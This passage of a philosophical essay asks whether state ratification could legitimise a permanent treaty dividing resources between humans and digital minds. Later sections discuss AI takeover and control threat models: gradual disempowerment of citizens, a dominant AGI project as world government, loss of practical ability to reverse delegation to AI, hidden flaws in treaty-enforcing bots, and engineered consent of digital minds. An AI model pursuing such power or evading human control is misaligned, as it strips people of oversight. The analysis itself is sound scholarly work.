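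South Africa, for example, could not escape the prohibition of apartheid by objecting once the prohibition had become a peremptory norm. Defending the government's objection in the name of self-determination would be perverse, since most South Africans could not vote. Padmanabhan accepts such exceptions. He thinks the community of states may set some limits that bind everyone, and that other restrictions on consent need a human rights justification proportionate to what they take away.

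The protective argument therefore supports a strong presumption that states may refuse new obligations, with exceptions for a few basic prohibitions. But the argument concerns only refusal, and under the model treaty no state refuses. A state's consent does not show that its people have consented, just as a landlord letting in a visitor does not show that the tenants invited him. The worse a state treats its people, the less its consent should reassure them.

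Padmanabhan's version would give the nurse little even in a well-governed country, because it treats self-determination as a right of the whole people. The Human Rights Committee will not hear an individual's complaint that a state has violated this right. The legal scholar Anne Peters, whom Padmanabhan criticises, thinks self-determination is better understood as each person's right to determine her fate in and through her community. Her version would entitle the nurse to a say in Kenya's decision but not to a veto.

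The right of self-determination is harder to reconcile with the treaty's second clause. An early draft of one covenant said that peoples "shall have" this right. The negotiators removed "shall", and the chairman of the drafting group explained that the change was meant to show that the right was permanent and did not end when a people gained its own state. It is hard to see how one government could use a permanent right to prevent its people from ever reconsidering who owns resources.

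### An exemption for democracies that disagree

Refusal might also matter because reasonable, well-informed people still disagree. Besson (2016) begins *State Consent and Disagreement in International Law-Making* with a puzzle. In a democracy, disagreement is a reason to vote by majority instead of giving everyone a veto. States disagree at least as much as citizens do, yet international law normally binds a state only if it consents.

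Besson solves the puzzle by giving consent a smaller role. She denies that consent gives international law its authority, partly because a person can consent to do something wrong. She argues that the authority comes mainly from co-ordination, because a rule that settles a good-faith disagreement can give everyone a reason to follow it. Buchanan and Keohane's case for supporting imperfect institutions also rests on co-ordination.

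A democratic state may nevertheless exempt itself by refusing consent. There is no worldwide electorate of equals that could fairly outvote it, so in Besson's view respecting its refusal is the best available way to give its citizens an equal voice. An undemocratic state cannot claim the exemption, because its government does not treat its own people as equals. Even a democracy cannot exempt itself from absolute duties such as the ban on torture.

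If a treaty has authority because it solves a co-ordination problem, then on Besson's account each state's moral position would be as follows.

| | Ratifies | Refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic state | Morally bound | Exempt, within limits |
| Undemocratic state | Morally bound | Still morally bound |

In the bottom row, an undemocratic government's signature makes no difference to whether its state is morally bound. If every state ratified the model treaty, about half of the ratifications would have no moral effect of their own, since V-Dem counts slightly more than half of all countries as autocracies. The other half would show only that no democracy had claimed an exemption. The treaty's authority would depend on whether it solved a problem that people had a duty to solve together.

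The treaty also lacks some features that make treaties suitable for people who disagree. Besson quotes the legal theorist Philip Allott's remark that a treaty is "disagreement reduced to writing". States that sign the same text can still disagree by making reservations or interpreting it differently. The model treaty allows neither reservations nor withdrawal, so people who later came to disagree with it would have few lawful ways to act on their views.

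Besson's account relies on Raz's point that deciding for oneself sometimes matters more than deciding correctly. Besson thinks this is even more important for states than for individuals, because a democratic state's independence reflects that of its members. But if the nurse opposes the treaty and Kenya ratifies it, Kenya's independence does not reflect hers. If deciding for oneself is so valuable, she could reasonably ask to decide about the treaty herself.

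### Peoples that found an institution together

Some philosophers see consent as a way for peoples to control their relations with one another. An international institution changes what its members can decide for themselves, so creating one is already an exercise of power between peoples. If a few countries could create an institution and enrol the rest, they would set the terms on which other peoples govern themselves. Requiring each state's consent at the founding protects the political autonomy of its people, meaning their ability to decide together how to live.

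Norwegian voters narrowly rejected membership of the European Community in 1972 and of the European Union in 1994. The EU can make many laws by majority vote, and these bind even the governments that voted against them. Joining would have given Norwegians a vote in a larger body but also let that body outvote them. Staying out might have been the wrong choice economically, but it would have been a serious matter for other Europeans to make that choice for them.

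On this view, an institution's legitimacy depends on its purpose, its power and its relations with other institutions, as well as on the consent given at its founding. A body that controlled land and energy would need to stay answerable to the peoples it governed long after they had founded it.

State consent has a moral function, but only where the state acts for a people. In 1994, Norwegians voted against joining the European Union and their government respected the result, so the refusal was theirs. A junta that joins an institution, by contrast, may be giving away autonomy that its people have never been able to exercise. Even in Norway, the referendum protected the ability of Norwegians to decide together, not each voter's choice, since nearly half of those who voted wanted to join.

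### The price of requiring everyone's agreement

A rule that lets weak states refuse also lets any state block an agreement that would help most of the others. Guzman (2011), in *The Consent Problem in International Law*, argues that governments have become far too attached to this rule. One of his examples is a state whose factories pollute its neighbour. Suppose, for illustration, that stricter controls would cost the polluter $6 billion a year and bring it cleaner air worth $2 billion, while the neighbour would gain cleaner air worth $7 billion.

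| | Benefit | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polluter | $2 billion | $6 billion | −$4 billion |
| Neighbour | $7 billion | $0 | $7 billion |
| Both together | $9 billion | $6 billion | $3 billion |

The controls would make the two countries $3 billion a year better off overall, but the polluter would lose $4 billion and so would presumably refuse. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it benefits somebody and harms nobody, and a Kaldor–Hicks improvement if the winners gain more than the losers lose. The controls meet only the second standard, and requiring consent tends to block such changes.

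The neighbour could solve the problem by paying the polluter between $4 billion and $7 billion a year, which would leave both better off. Guzman's main concern is that such payments become very hard to arrange as the number of countries grows, though it may also seem unfair that the victim has to pay. Twenty-three states negotiated the original postwar trade agreement, and the World Trade Organization had 153 members when he was writing, which raised the number of possible pairs of countries from 253 to 11,628. The WTO's Doha Round of trade talks had begun in 2001 and showed no sign of ending in agreement.

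Fishing adds a free-rider problem, because each country does best if all the others limit their catch and it does not. At a UN conference in 1958, governments recognised that modern fishing endangered some stocks, but they agreed on little more than further negotiation. Iceland then claimed exclusive fishing rights out to 12 miles from its coast, and extended the claim to 50 miles in 1972 and 200 in 1975. Its patrols boarded British boats and cut their lines. By 1982, 55 states claimed economic zones of 200 miles, and another 22 claimed fishing zones of that width. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea accepted 200-mile zones that year. Governments that had opposed the zones consented once refusing could no longer restore the old arrangement.

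Guzman wants to keep consent, which he considers useful protection against harmful rules. He mainly wants governments to give more weight to non-binding standards from international organisations and to the reasoning of international courts. This caution is sensible, because a Kaldor–Hicks improvement can be very unjust. The dam between Upriver and Downriver produced a large net gain by flooding a million people's homes. If states could impose any change that produced a net gain, poor countries might often bear the losses, as the people in the valley did.

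Guzman's objection and the argument from autonomy are easier to reconcile than they look. The EU's members each agreed to join and then let majorities make many of the later decisions, which is why Guzman treats the EU as the great exception to the problem he describes. A people can therefore control whether it enters an institution without having a veto over everything the institution does. But its ability to leave, as Britain did in 2020, also matters.

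Every state has agreed to the model treaty, so Guzman's complaint does not apply to its adoption. The complaint applies unusually strongly, however, to later changes. A single government can often block a change to an ordinary treaty that would benefit everyone else, whereas all governments acting together could not change the shares in the model treaty, even if everyone wanted them to.

He also calls unanimity the best available evidence that a rule will increase global well-being, because each state presumably expects to gain. But he adds that this assumes decision-makers pursue the public interest as they see it. If they do not, unanimity is evidence only that the decision-makers themselves expect to gain. So if two hundred states ratify the model treaty, the nurse might learn mostly that their governments expect to benefit.

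### Replacing consent with something else

Almost nobody personally consents to treaties, so a defender might look for something that binds people as consent does without requiring their consent.

#### What she would have agreed to

Hypothetical consent is the consent a person would give under suitable conditions, for example if she were well informed and bargaining on fair terms. Anyone who appeals to it must specify those conditions and give some reason to think that she would agree under them.

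Hypothetical consent has real force in some cases. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient because she would want the operation and nobody can ask her. But if a person is awake, it would be strange not to ask her just because her answer seems predictable. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Ronald Dworkin describes a man who would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because he did not know its value. On Tuesday he learns that it is worth much more. Nobody may force him to sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the grounds that he would have accepted the offer on Monday. A permanent division of resources raises the same problem on a larger scale, since people would be giving up things whose value nobody yet knows.

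A defender might reply that the right question is what reasonable people would accept if they knew everything relevant. But then the argument depends on whether the terms are good, as with Wolff's imaginary agreement among nations, and ratification is at most weak evidence of that. A further difficulty, which Follesdal notes, is that such reasoning may show that states have reasons to follow some rule without showing why they must follow this one rather than another that would work equally well. Reasonable people might accept a human share of 1, 2 or 5 per cent. Ratification could usefully settle which share applies, but it would not show that the nurse had chosen it.

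#### When refusing would be wrong

David Estlund developed the idea of normative consent in *Democratic Authority* (2008), mainly to explain how a democratic state can have authority over citizens who never accepted it. Estlund argues that refusal can be void, just as consent can. If it would be morally wrong for a person to refuse to accept an authority, she has the same duty to obey as if she had agreed. In his example, a flight attendant takes charge after a plane crash and tells a passenger to help the injured. The passenger can't escape the duty by rejecting her authority.

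The defender must therefore show that the nurse would be wrong to refuse, and must do so without assuming that the treaty already binds her. This might be possible if the treaty were the only way to avoid a catastrophe, but it is much harder if other treaties would also avoid it. The nurse doesn't seem to be doing anything wrong if she refuses this treaty but says she would accept one with a larger human share, or with the same share and a right to review it every fifty years.

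Even a wrongful refusal can still count. Suppose a man refuses to donate bone marrow to his dying brother because of a quarrel over money. He may be acting terribly, but the doctors still may not take it by force. Estlund's argument concerns the duty to obey an authority, but the model treaty would also take away a claim that the nurse may have. So even if the argument showed that she ought to obey the treaty's officials, it might not show that she had lost the claim.

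Universal ratification could make it wrong to obstruct the treaty, because obstruction might do serious harm once every government had begun to rely on it. But someone who is wrong to refuse consent still hasn't given it. Estlund's theory explains how she might have a duty without agreeing.

#### When obedience helps her act well

Raz's theory, which Lefkowitz applies to international law, does not depend on consent even in this indirect way. Philosophers call it the service conception, because an authority earns obedience by helping people act on their own reasons. A doctor who wants to avoid poisoning her patients has reason to follow a competent drug regulator's rules, because she will make fewer mistakes that way than by testing the drugs herself.

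This makes authority vary from person to person. In Raz's example, an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs, though she may be on other matters. A treaty could therefore bind the nurse on some questions without binding an economist who understood them better. Besson's emphasis on co-ordination reduces this variation, since even the best driver has to use the same side of the road as everybody else. But the defender still has to identify the reasons the nurse already has, show that the treaty would help her act on them, and meet Raz's condition about matters that people should decide for themselves.

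A treaty that nobody can change is also poorly suited to this kind of authority. A drug regulator serves people well partly because it withdraws a medicine when new evidence shows it is dangerous. Shares that suited eight billion people might be absurd for one billion or a hundred billion, and no official could adjust them. On Raz's account, the treaty would lose its authority if following it stopped helping people to act on their reasons, whatever the second clause said about permanence.

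As long as the treaty helped, the nurse might have an excellent reason to comply with it. Kenya's ratification could even make compliance useful by ensuring that everyone around her followed the same rules. But this would not mean that she had consented to the treaty. A doctor still needs a patient's consent to operate, even if the patient always does better by following the doctor's advice.

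## A treaty fixing humanity's share against digital minds

The model treaty's first clause gives humans a fixed share of all resources but leaves its size open. Philosophers have suggested figures from a tenth down to less than a hundred-thousandth, so the nurse might reasonably want to know which one her government has in mind.

### Why anyone would divide resources in advance

Shulman and Bostrom worry that familiar political principles could leave humans with almost nothing. Digital minds with equal rights could multiply until they were the overwhelming majority of voters, and under ordinary democratic rules they would then control welfare payments and property law. Humans could prevent this by denying them rights, but people have used much the same reasoning to defend oppressing other humans. Humans could also avoid the conflict by not creating such minds, as an argument by the philosopher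 Nicholas Agar suggests, but anyone who thinks it good to bring happy beings into existence would consider that an enormous loss.

An early division of resources might satisfy both sides tolerably well. Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies.

| Policy | Humans | Super-beneficiaries | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | Best from an ordinary human point of view |
| B | 0% | 100% | Best for a utilitarian who wants the largest total of well-being |
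| C | 0.01% | 99.99% | About 99.99% as good as B for the utilitarian, and perhaps more than 90% as desirable as A for humans |

Policy C looks good to humans only if digital minds create enormous wealth. It also suits people who are unsure which of the two moral theories is right, since it does fairly well under both. But the 90 per cent figure is a rough judgment that depends on what people want. Someone who mainly wants a long and comfortable life might accept the policy, while someone who wants humans to go on steering the future probably would not, because 0.01 per cent of all resources may give humans very little influence.

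In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) later suggested, very tentatively, some minimum levels for humanity's share, with the case for them weakening as the level rises. At the lowest level, everybody should have access to a fantastically good life. A more demanding level would give each person one quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, assuming nobody else out there has a claim to them. At the highest level, the existing human population would control something like 10 per cent of all natural resources and wealth, broadly distributed.

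### What each person would get

There are about 8.2 billion people. If they split 0.01 per cent of all resources equally, each gets

0.0001 ÷ 8,200,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁴

of the total. An equal split of 10 per cent gives each person a thousand times as much.

| Human share | Humanity's part of the total | Each person's part | Each person's part of today's world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quadrillionth per person | 0.00082% | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 12 cents a year |
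| 0.01%, split equally | 0.01% | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | $1.40 a year |
| 10%, split equally | 10% | 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | $1,400 a year |

The last column assumes a world economy of roughly $115 trillion a year, and shows how much these proposals depend on growth. Output would have to grow 10,000-fold before a 0.01 per cent share equalled everything humans produce now, which would take about 310 years at 3 per cent a year. Digital minds might achieve that growth far sooner, but a treaty that applied the 0.01 per cent share from its first day would starve most of the people it was supposed to protect.

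The arithmetic also depends on everyone agreeing who is human. Bostrom and Shulman think that a person could survive as a computer emulation of her brain. If emulated people counted as human, one of them could make ten billion copies of herself and claim more than half of the human share. If emulations didn't count, a dying woman who chose emulation would forfeit her portion. Bostrom and Shulman also think it plausible that past generations deserve some consideration, perhaps more than 1 per cent of humanity's allocation, on the grounds that carrying out the wishes of the dead can benefit them.

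Suppose Kenyans voted to let their government "settle humanity's share" with digital minds. The government could return with 10 per cent, 0.01 per cent or a quadrillionth for each person, and in every case claim to have done what the voters asked. The largest of these shares is more than ten thousand times the smallest, so the vote would leave the terms almost entirely to the government. A vote on a particular number would be better, but only if it also settled what the number was a share of, when it took effect and who counted as human.

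### When governments hold the share

Under the first clause, humans hold their share collectively, which in practice might mean that governments hold it for them. If humanity received 10 per cent of all resources and the treaty allocated it by population, Kenya's government would receive about 0.07 per cent of the total. If the government passed on only a tenth of that, the nurse would be no better off than if humanity had received 1 per cent and split it equally among all people. Autocratic governments, by V-Dem's classification, would hold about three quarters of the human share, and whoever overthrew one of them would presumably take over its portion. Pogge's objection to letting a gang sell a country's oil would then apply to that whole portion.

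A draft treaty from January 2026 illustrates the problem on a smaller scale. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, sets out terms for a joint project, led by democracies, to build AGI. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. The draft reserves 10 per cent of the project's equity for all countries in good standing, half split equally among them and half by population. If 190 countries qualified, Iceland would get about a hundred times as much per resident as India. The equity would belong to the countries, and the draft does not require governments to share the proceeds with anyone.

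A treaty could instead give each person an account that no government may tax or seize. That would fit Bostrom and Shulman's call for a broad distribution, and it would remove the nurse's worry about Kenya's treasury. But someone would have to enforce this rule, and the treaty needs ratification from the governments most likely to break it.

### The nearest real proposals

No government has proposed dividing all resources with digital minds. The closest plan is a global convention to govern an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI makes technology advance many times faster than it does now. The philosopher William MacAskill suggested the convention in January 2026, in a series of notes on international AI projects listed in Forethought's *Articles by William MacAskill*.

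Under the plan, a panel of experts would decide when the explosion was about to start, using technical benchmarks as a guide. The United States would then pause frontier AI development for one month, as it had promised in advance, and convene the other countries that had verifiably paused. Delegates would draft treaties on subjects that have little law so far, including energy and materials in space, new uses of the oceans, and what rights digital beings should have. MacAskill expects the United States would probably still make the final decisions, because it might not take part otherwise. He compares this with the founding of the United Nations, whose charter he describes as almost entirely American.

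One month is very short compared with the High Seas Treaty, which took nearly two decades of talks and another two and a half years to enter into force. MacAskill answers that countries could do most of the drafting beforehand, that AI could help the delegates deliberate, and that the pause could be extended. He also thinks the convention might postpone some decisions, for example by restricting the seizure of resources in space so that nobody fixes the division too early. The convention could therefore produce something like the model treaty or a ban on making one.

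*Preparing for the intelligence explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) includes races to grab resources beyond Earth and the arrival of digital beings among the challenges that people cannot always wait for future AI systems to handle. If one country has already occupied the asteroids, a later conference on how to share them may have little left to divide.

Britain has proposed an agreement on control rather than resources. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027 and wants it to adopt a "Manchester Compact". The compact has four guardrails: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and incidents, independent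 experts should be able to check developers' work, and the public should be confident that AI serves good purposes.

Burnham said that elected governments serving the public must shape the future of AI. That is close to the view that only elected governments have a mandate, but the G20 includes China and Saudi Arabia, and it includes Kenya only through the African Union. Applying the word "always" to today's systems is sensible, since nobody can yet verify what very capable AI would do if left alone. But a permanent rule would decide that a digital mind with interests like a person's may never govern itself, before anyone has met such a mind.

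### Testing the treaty against the Complex Standard

Buchanan and Keohane presume that an institution is illegitimate without the ongoing consent of democracies that respect rights. Under the second clause, democracies consent only once, and the treaty would still bind them if all of them wanted to leave in 2060. Consenting to permanence itself would not solve this problem, because ongoing consent matters as a way for states to check whether an institution is doing its job, and they cannot check that on the day they sign, before it has done anything.

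Their consent might not be voluntary even on that day. *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, a note by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government. Poor countries that refused a bad deal in trade talks could at least trade with each other. A country that refused the terms of a single dominant AI power might have no comparable alternative, and Forethought's draft would bar countries not in good standing from all AI-related trade. Signing could be sensible for Kenya in that position, but its signature would be little evidence that the terms were fair.

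A dominant state might also be able to ignore the treaty afterwards. MacAskill raises this objection to his own convention and replies that the United States might keep its word anyway, or that negotiators could build in guarantees, such as making further AI development a joint project. The exchange is more lopsided under the model treaty, because weaker states would permanently give up their claims to the rest of the world's resources in return for a promise they might be unable to enforce.

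The basic rights that must be respected include a right to subsistence. A large share of a rich future would easily satisfy that right, but 0.01 per cent of a world no richer than ours would not, so whether the treaty meets the requirement depends on a forecast of future wealth. Buchanan and Keohane also think that the content of rights changes as the standard threats to people change. Losing the ability to earn a living could become one of those threats, and a guaranteed human share might then protect subsistence as courts now protect physical security.

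Buchanan and Keohane's criterion concerns human rights, so on a literal reading it does not protect digital minds. A treaty could meet it while letting server owners torture the minds running on their machines. But their underlying concern is serious injustice, so one could extend the criterion to digital minds without changing its purpose.

Comparative benefit depends on what would happen without an agreement. Suppose that humans would either keep nearly everything, with probability *p*, or lose everything. From the human point of view, these outcomes score 1 and 0, and Policy C scores 0.9, in line with Shulman and Bostrom's estimate. The treaty is better than no agreement if *p* is below 0.9, meaning that the chance of losing everything is above 10 per cent. Some people would put that chance far higher and others far lower, so they will disagree about the benefit even if they share the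 same values.

Buchanan and Keohane also ask whether a feasible alternative would do much better, which is a harder test for a defender of the permanent treaty. If a treaty with the same shares and a right of review would protect people nearly as well and restrict their freedom less, being better than a free-for-all isn't enough to justify the permanent treaty.

A new institution has no record by which to judge its integrity. But Buchanan and Keohane add that people should presume an institution illegitimate if its own procedures predictably defeat its goals. The model treaty's goal is presumably to keep humans secure. If the human population grew tenfold, each person's portion would fall by 90%, and the second clause would prevent anyone from correcting this.

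The treaty does worst on openness to criticism. Its officials could publish every account, justify each controversial policy in public and give critics time to respond, as Buchanan and Keohane want. They could even change who audits them. But critics must also be able to challenge what an institution is for, and the treaty's main decision, the size of humanity's share, would already be fixed. Even if a journalist proved that the negotiators had miscalculated the share by a factor of ten, nobody could change it.

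### People who are not born yet

At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, as many people will be born in the next 63 years as are alive today. None of them could vote for a government that ratifies the treaty now. Ordinary laws also bind people born later, but those people can repeal them. The model treaty would give ownership to the first generation and let later generations inherit only what was left.

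Thomas Jefferson thought no generation had such a power. In a letter to James Madison in 1789, he argued that the earth belongs to the living, and calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults alive at any time would be dead in about nineteen years. He concluded that constitutions and laws should lapse after that. Madison replied that the dead leave improvements as well as burdens, so the living may owe them something in return, and that property would lose much of its value if the laws protecting it were always about to expire. Both replies help the treaty's defender a little, because future humans might be very grateful for a guaranteed share, and a guarantee that might soon lapse is worth less.

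Shulman and Bostrom mention that a large decision changes which people come into existence, since it alters who meets whom and when they have children. A woman born in 2150 under the treaty would probably never have existed without it, so she could hardly say that it had made her worse off. Her complaint against the treaty therefore looks weak on the harm account of consent, but it survives on the autonomy account, because she is living under a permanent decision that neither she nor anyone answerable to her can revisit.

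### A treaty that has to be renewed

The periodic reaffirmation that Buchanan and Keohane suggest would remove part of the problem. Suppose the treaty kept the same shares, but every state had to renew it by referendum every 25 years, and the old shares stayed in place during any renegotiation.

| Part of the standard | Permanent treaty | Treaty renewed every 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Ongoing democratic consent | Lost as soon as democracies change their minds | Possible, if they can really refuse |
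| Basic rights | Depends on a forecast of future wealth | Same at first, but states can raise a share that proves too small |
| Comparative benefit | Beats no agreement if the danger is large enough | Probably greater, unless renewal restarts the conflict |
| Integrity | Unknown at signing, and irrelevant to the shares later | Unknown at signing, but states can act on the record |
| Openness to criticism | Critics can expose a mistake in the shares but not correct it | Critics can influence the next renewal |

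Forethought's draft already uses a version of this idea. It is written as an interim arrangement and requires definitive terms within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. Its model is Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, which began under interim agreements in 1964 and moved to permanent ones in 1973, after its members had seen how satellites worked in practice. The draft gives the United States 52 per cent of the votes and acknowledges that its small group of founders is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people. A deadline for better terms makes that easier to accept, though the founders would enter the second negotiation with all the power they had gained from the first.

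Renewal has a serious drawback for humans, because they may never again be as strong as they are at the start. At the first renewal, digital minds or the people who own them might control most of the economy, and Kenyans voting in a referendum would then only be asking for the human share to be left alone. Bostrom and Shulman also point out that events could speed up. If a society of digital minds ran a thousand times faster than ours and had one major upheaval per century of its own time, humans would live through one about every 37 days, and a person would need to survive about 800 to reach eighty. They conclude that human security would require extremely stable institutions.

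AI might also make such stability possible for the first time. Past treaties that were declared permanent lasted only as long as enough people were willing to uphold them. Bostrom and Shulman describe "treaty bots", AI systems built to enforce an agreement exactly and copied unchanged indefinitely. Each side would have to be sure that the other had not hidden a flaw in the bot. One solution is for the less sophisticated side to design the bot and the more sophisticated side to inspect it. For example, Kenya might design a bot for the United States to inspect. This fails if the less sophisticated side cannot build a good enough bot, and most states currently cannot.

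The same paper warns against making too many specific permanent choices early, especially ones that could remove the will to reverse them. It recommends leaving room for careful reflection and letting the long-term future depend on its outcome. A treaty bot would follow that advice if it enforced the right to hold a review every 25 years, but not if it enforced a particular percentage forever, in which case an error in the percentage would last as long as the bot did.

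Even a right of review may mean little by the time anyone uses it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the practical ability to reverse a delegation is what matters, since an organisation may keep its legal authority over an AI system but have no workable way to do without it. If digital minds ran Kenya's hospitals, banks and power stations, a vote against renewal could threaten all three. Countries can make it easier to refuse renewal by keeping independent fallback systems and people who know how to operate them. For renewal to be a real choice, a treaty would have to require these precautions and test them.

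### Rulers who no longer need their people

Renewal also assumes that governments will represent their people at least as well in 25 years as they do today. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives reasons to doubt this. It argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This dependence may restrain governments even more than elections do. It also restrains dictators, because their secret police are people who can refuse to shoot.

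AI could weaken each of these restraints without any machine rebelling. Suppose a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxing people's work and spending. A general strike that halves those taxes costs it 40 per cent of its revenue. If machines later supply 95 per cent of revenue, the same strike costs it 2.5 per cent. Automated surveillance might also find the organisers before the strike begins, and automated police would not sympathise with them. Citizens might still vote, but officials would increasingly rely on AI to draft and interpret laws.

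Replacing the people rulers depend on with machines would undermine one of the better arguments that governments speak for their people. Wilson's account bases sovereignty on the cooperation by which a population keeps its rulers in power. That cooperation was already weak evidence of consent when people obeyed out of fear. A ruler whose soldiers, clerks and taxpayers were all machines would not need it, so his staying in power would be no evidence that the people consented.

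Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments with "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and can neglect their citizens. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue that governments should tax AI now, before they lose the incentive to do so. It overstates the point by saying that most people in oil states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is false of both countries. The evidence that oil makes countries less democratic is mixed, and the effect is not automatic. Norway became rich on oil and stayed democratic, probably because its institutions were already strong when the money arrived. Its example gives some support for acting early.

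*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. Much of the argument does depend on this assumption, because a state that can automate its tax office but not its army still needs soldiers. But there is little sign of an interruption so far, and the Prime Minister's Office describes frontier models as advancing much faster than anyone expected. The mechanism could also do considerable damage before machines replaced everybody.

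A more practical reply is that governments can redistribute the gains. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of company for AI agents, suggests payments to people who lose their jobs and political remedies for other losses of power. It also notes that nobody knows where the profits of automation will go, because that depends on conditions in many markets. Redistribution could keep people comfortable, but only if voters keep supporting it, and Kulveit and colleagues worry about governments that no longer need to care how people vote. Redistribution is therefore most reliable if citizens secure it while they still have some leverage.

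Acting early and avoiding early permanent choices conflict less than they may seem to, because the model treaty's fixed share is both a floor and a ceiling. It guarantees that humans will never have less than, say, 10 per cent, but it also gives up any claim to more. The nurse loses nothing if her government secures a permanent floor for her, and it needs little authority from her to do so, just as a stranger may put money in her bank account. The ceiling gives up something that may be hers, so it requires a mandate. States could make the floor permanent now and leave the rest open, as long as the guarantee went directly to people and did not depend on the goodwill of their future rulers.

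### The other party to the division

If a treaty permanently guarantees humans a share of at least 10 per cent, it also permanently limits digital minds to at most 90 per cent, although they were not parties to it. This would be true even if every human being signed the treaty in person. People can give up only their own claims, so humans cannot give up digital minds' claims for them, even unanimously.

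When the treaty is ratified, there may be no digital minds to ask for consent. Later there may be billions, but unlike in human elections, whoever owned the most hardware could make the most voters. Shulman and Bostrom suggest treating digital minds like humans with the same powers. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would limit how many they made, and if people could copy themselves, the law might make each person share one vote with all of her copies. These rules seem fair, but humans would write them, and the choice of rule could decide whether digital minds had most of the votes or almost none.

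The creators of digital minds could also build them to agree. Shulman and Bostrom consider creating a large majority of contented digital minds who want to uphold the human share and would pass that wish on to the minds they design. They ask whether this would be wrong in the way that genetically engineering obedient children seems wrong, and point out two differences. Parents could leave a child's natural starting point alone, whereas a programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences. An engineered child might also suffer from a conflict between the implanted wish and her other desires, which a careful designer could avoid in a digital mind.

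These differences may show that it is permissible to create such minds, but they do not make the minds' agreement evidence that the terms are fair. If a company builds a mind that likes the treaty and copies it a million times, the million-to-nil vote is the result of one decision by the company. The vote resembles Saddam Hussein's referendum, except that the voters would be sincere. In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman say that informed consent does not reliably protect even AIs as capable as a human adult if somebody has engineered that consent, or if one unusually compliant mind can copy itself into an exploited underclass. They also oppose creating minds that would probably suffer, even if those minds are built to be glad that they exist.

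Minds whose designers had not aimed at any particular answer might give better evidence. Bostrom and Shulman suggest keeping earlier saved versions of a digital mind, which could approve or veto later changes to its motives. A version saved before the mind was trained to favour the treaty could give its view of the terms, although its makers would have shaped that version too. Without such a test, the case for the human share has to rest on the terms themselves. Digital minds would give up one part in ten thousand to let their creators live well if the human share were 0.01 per cent, but a thousand times as much if it were 10 per cent.
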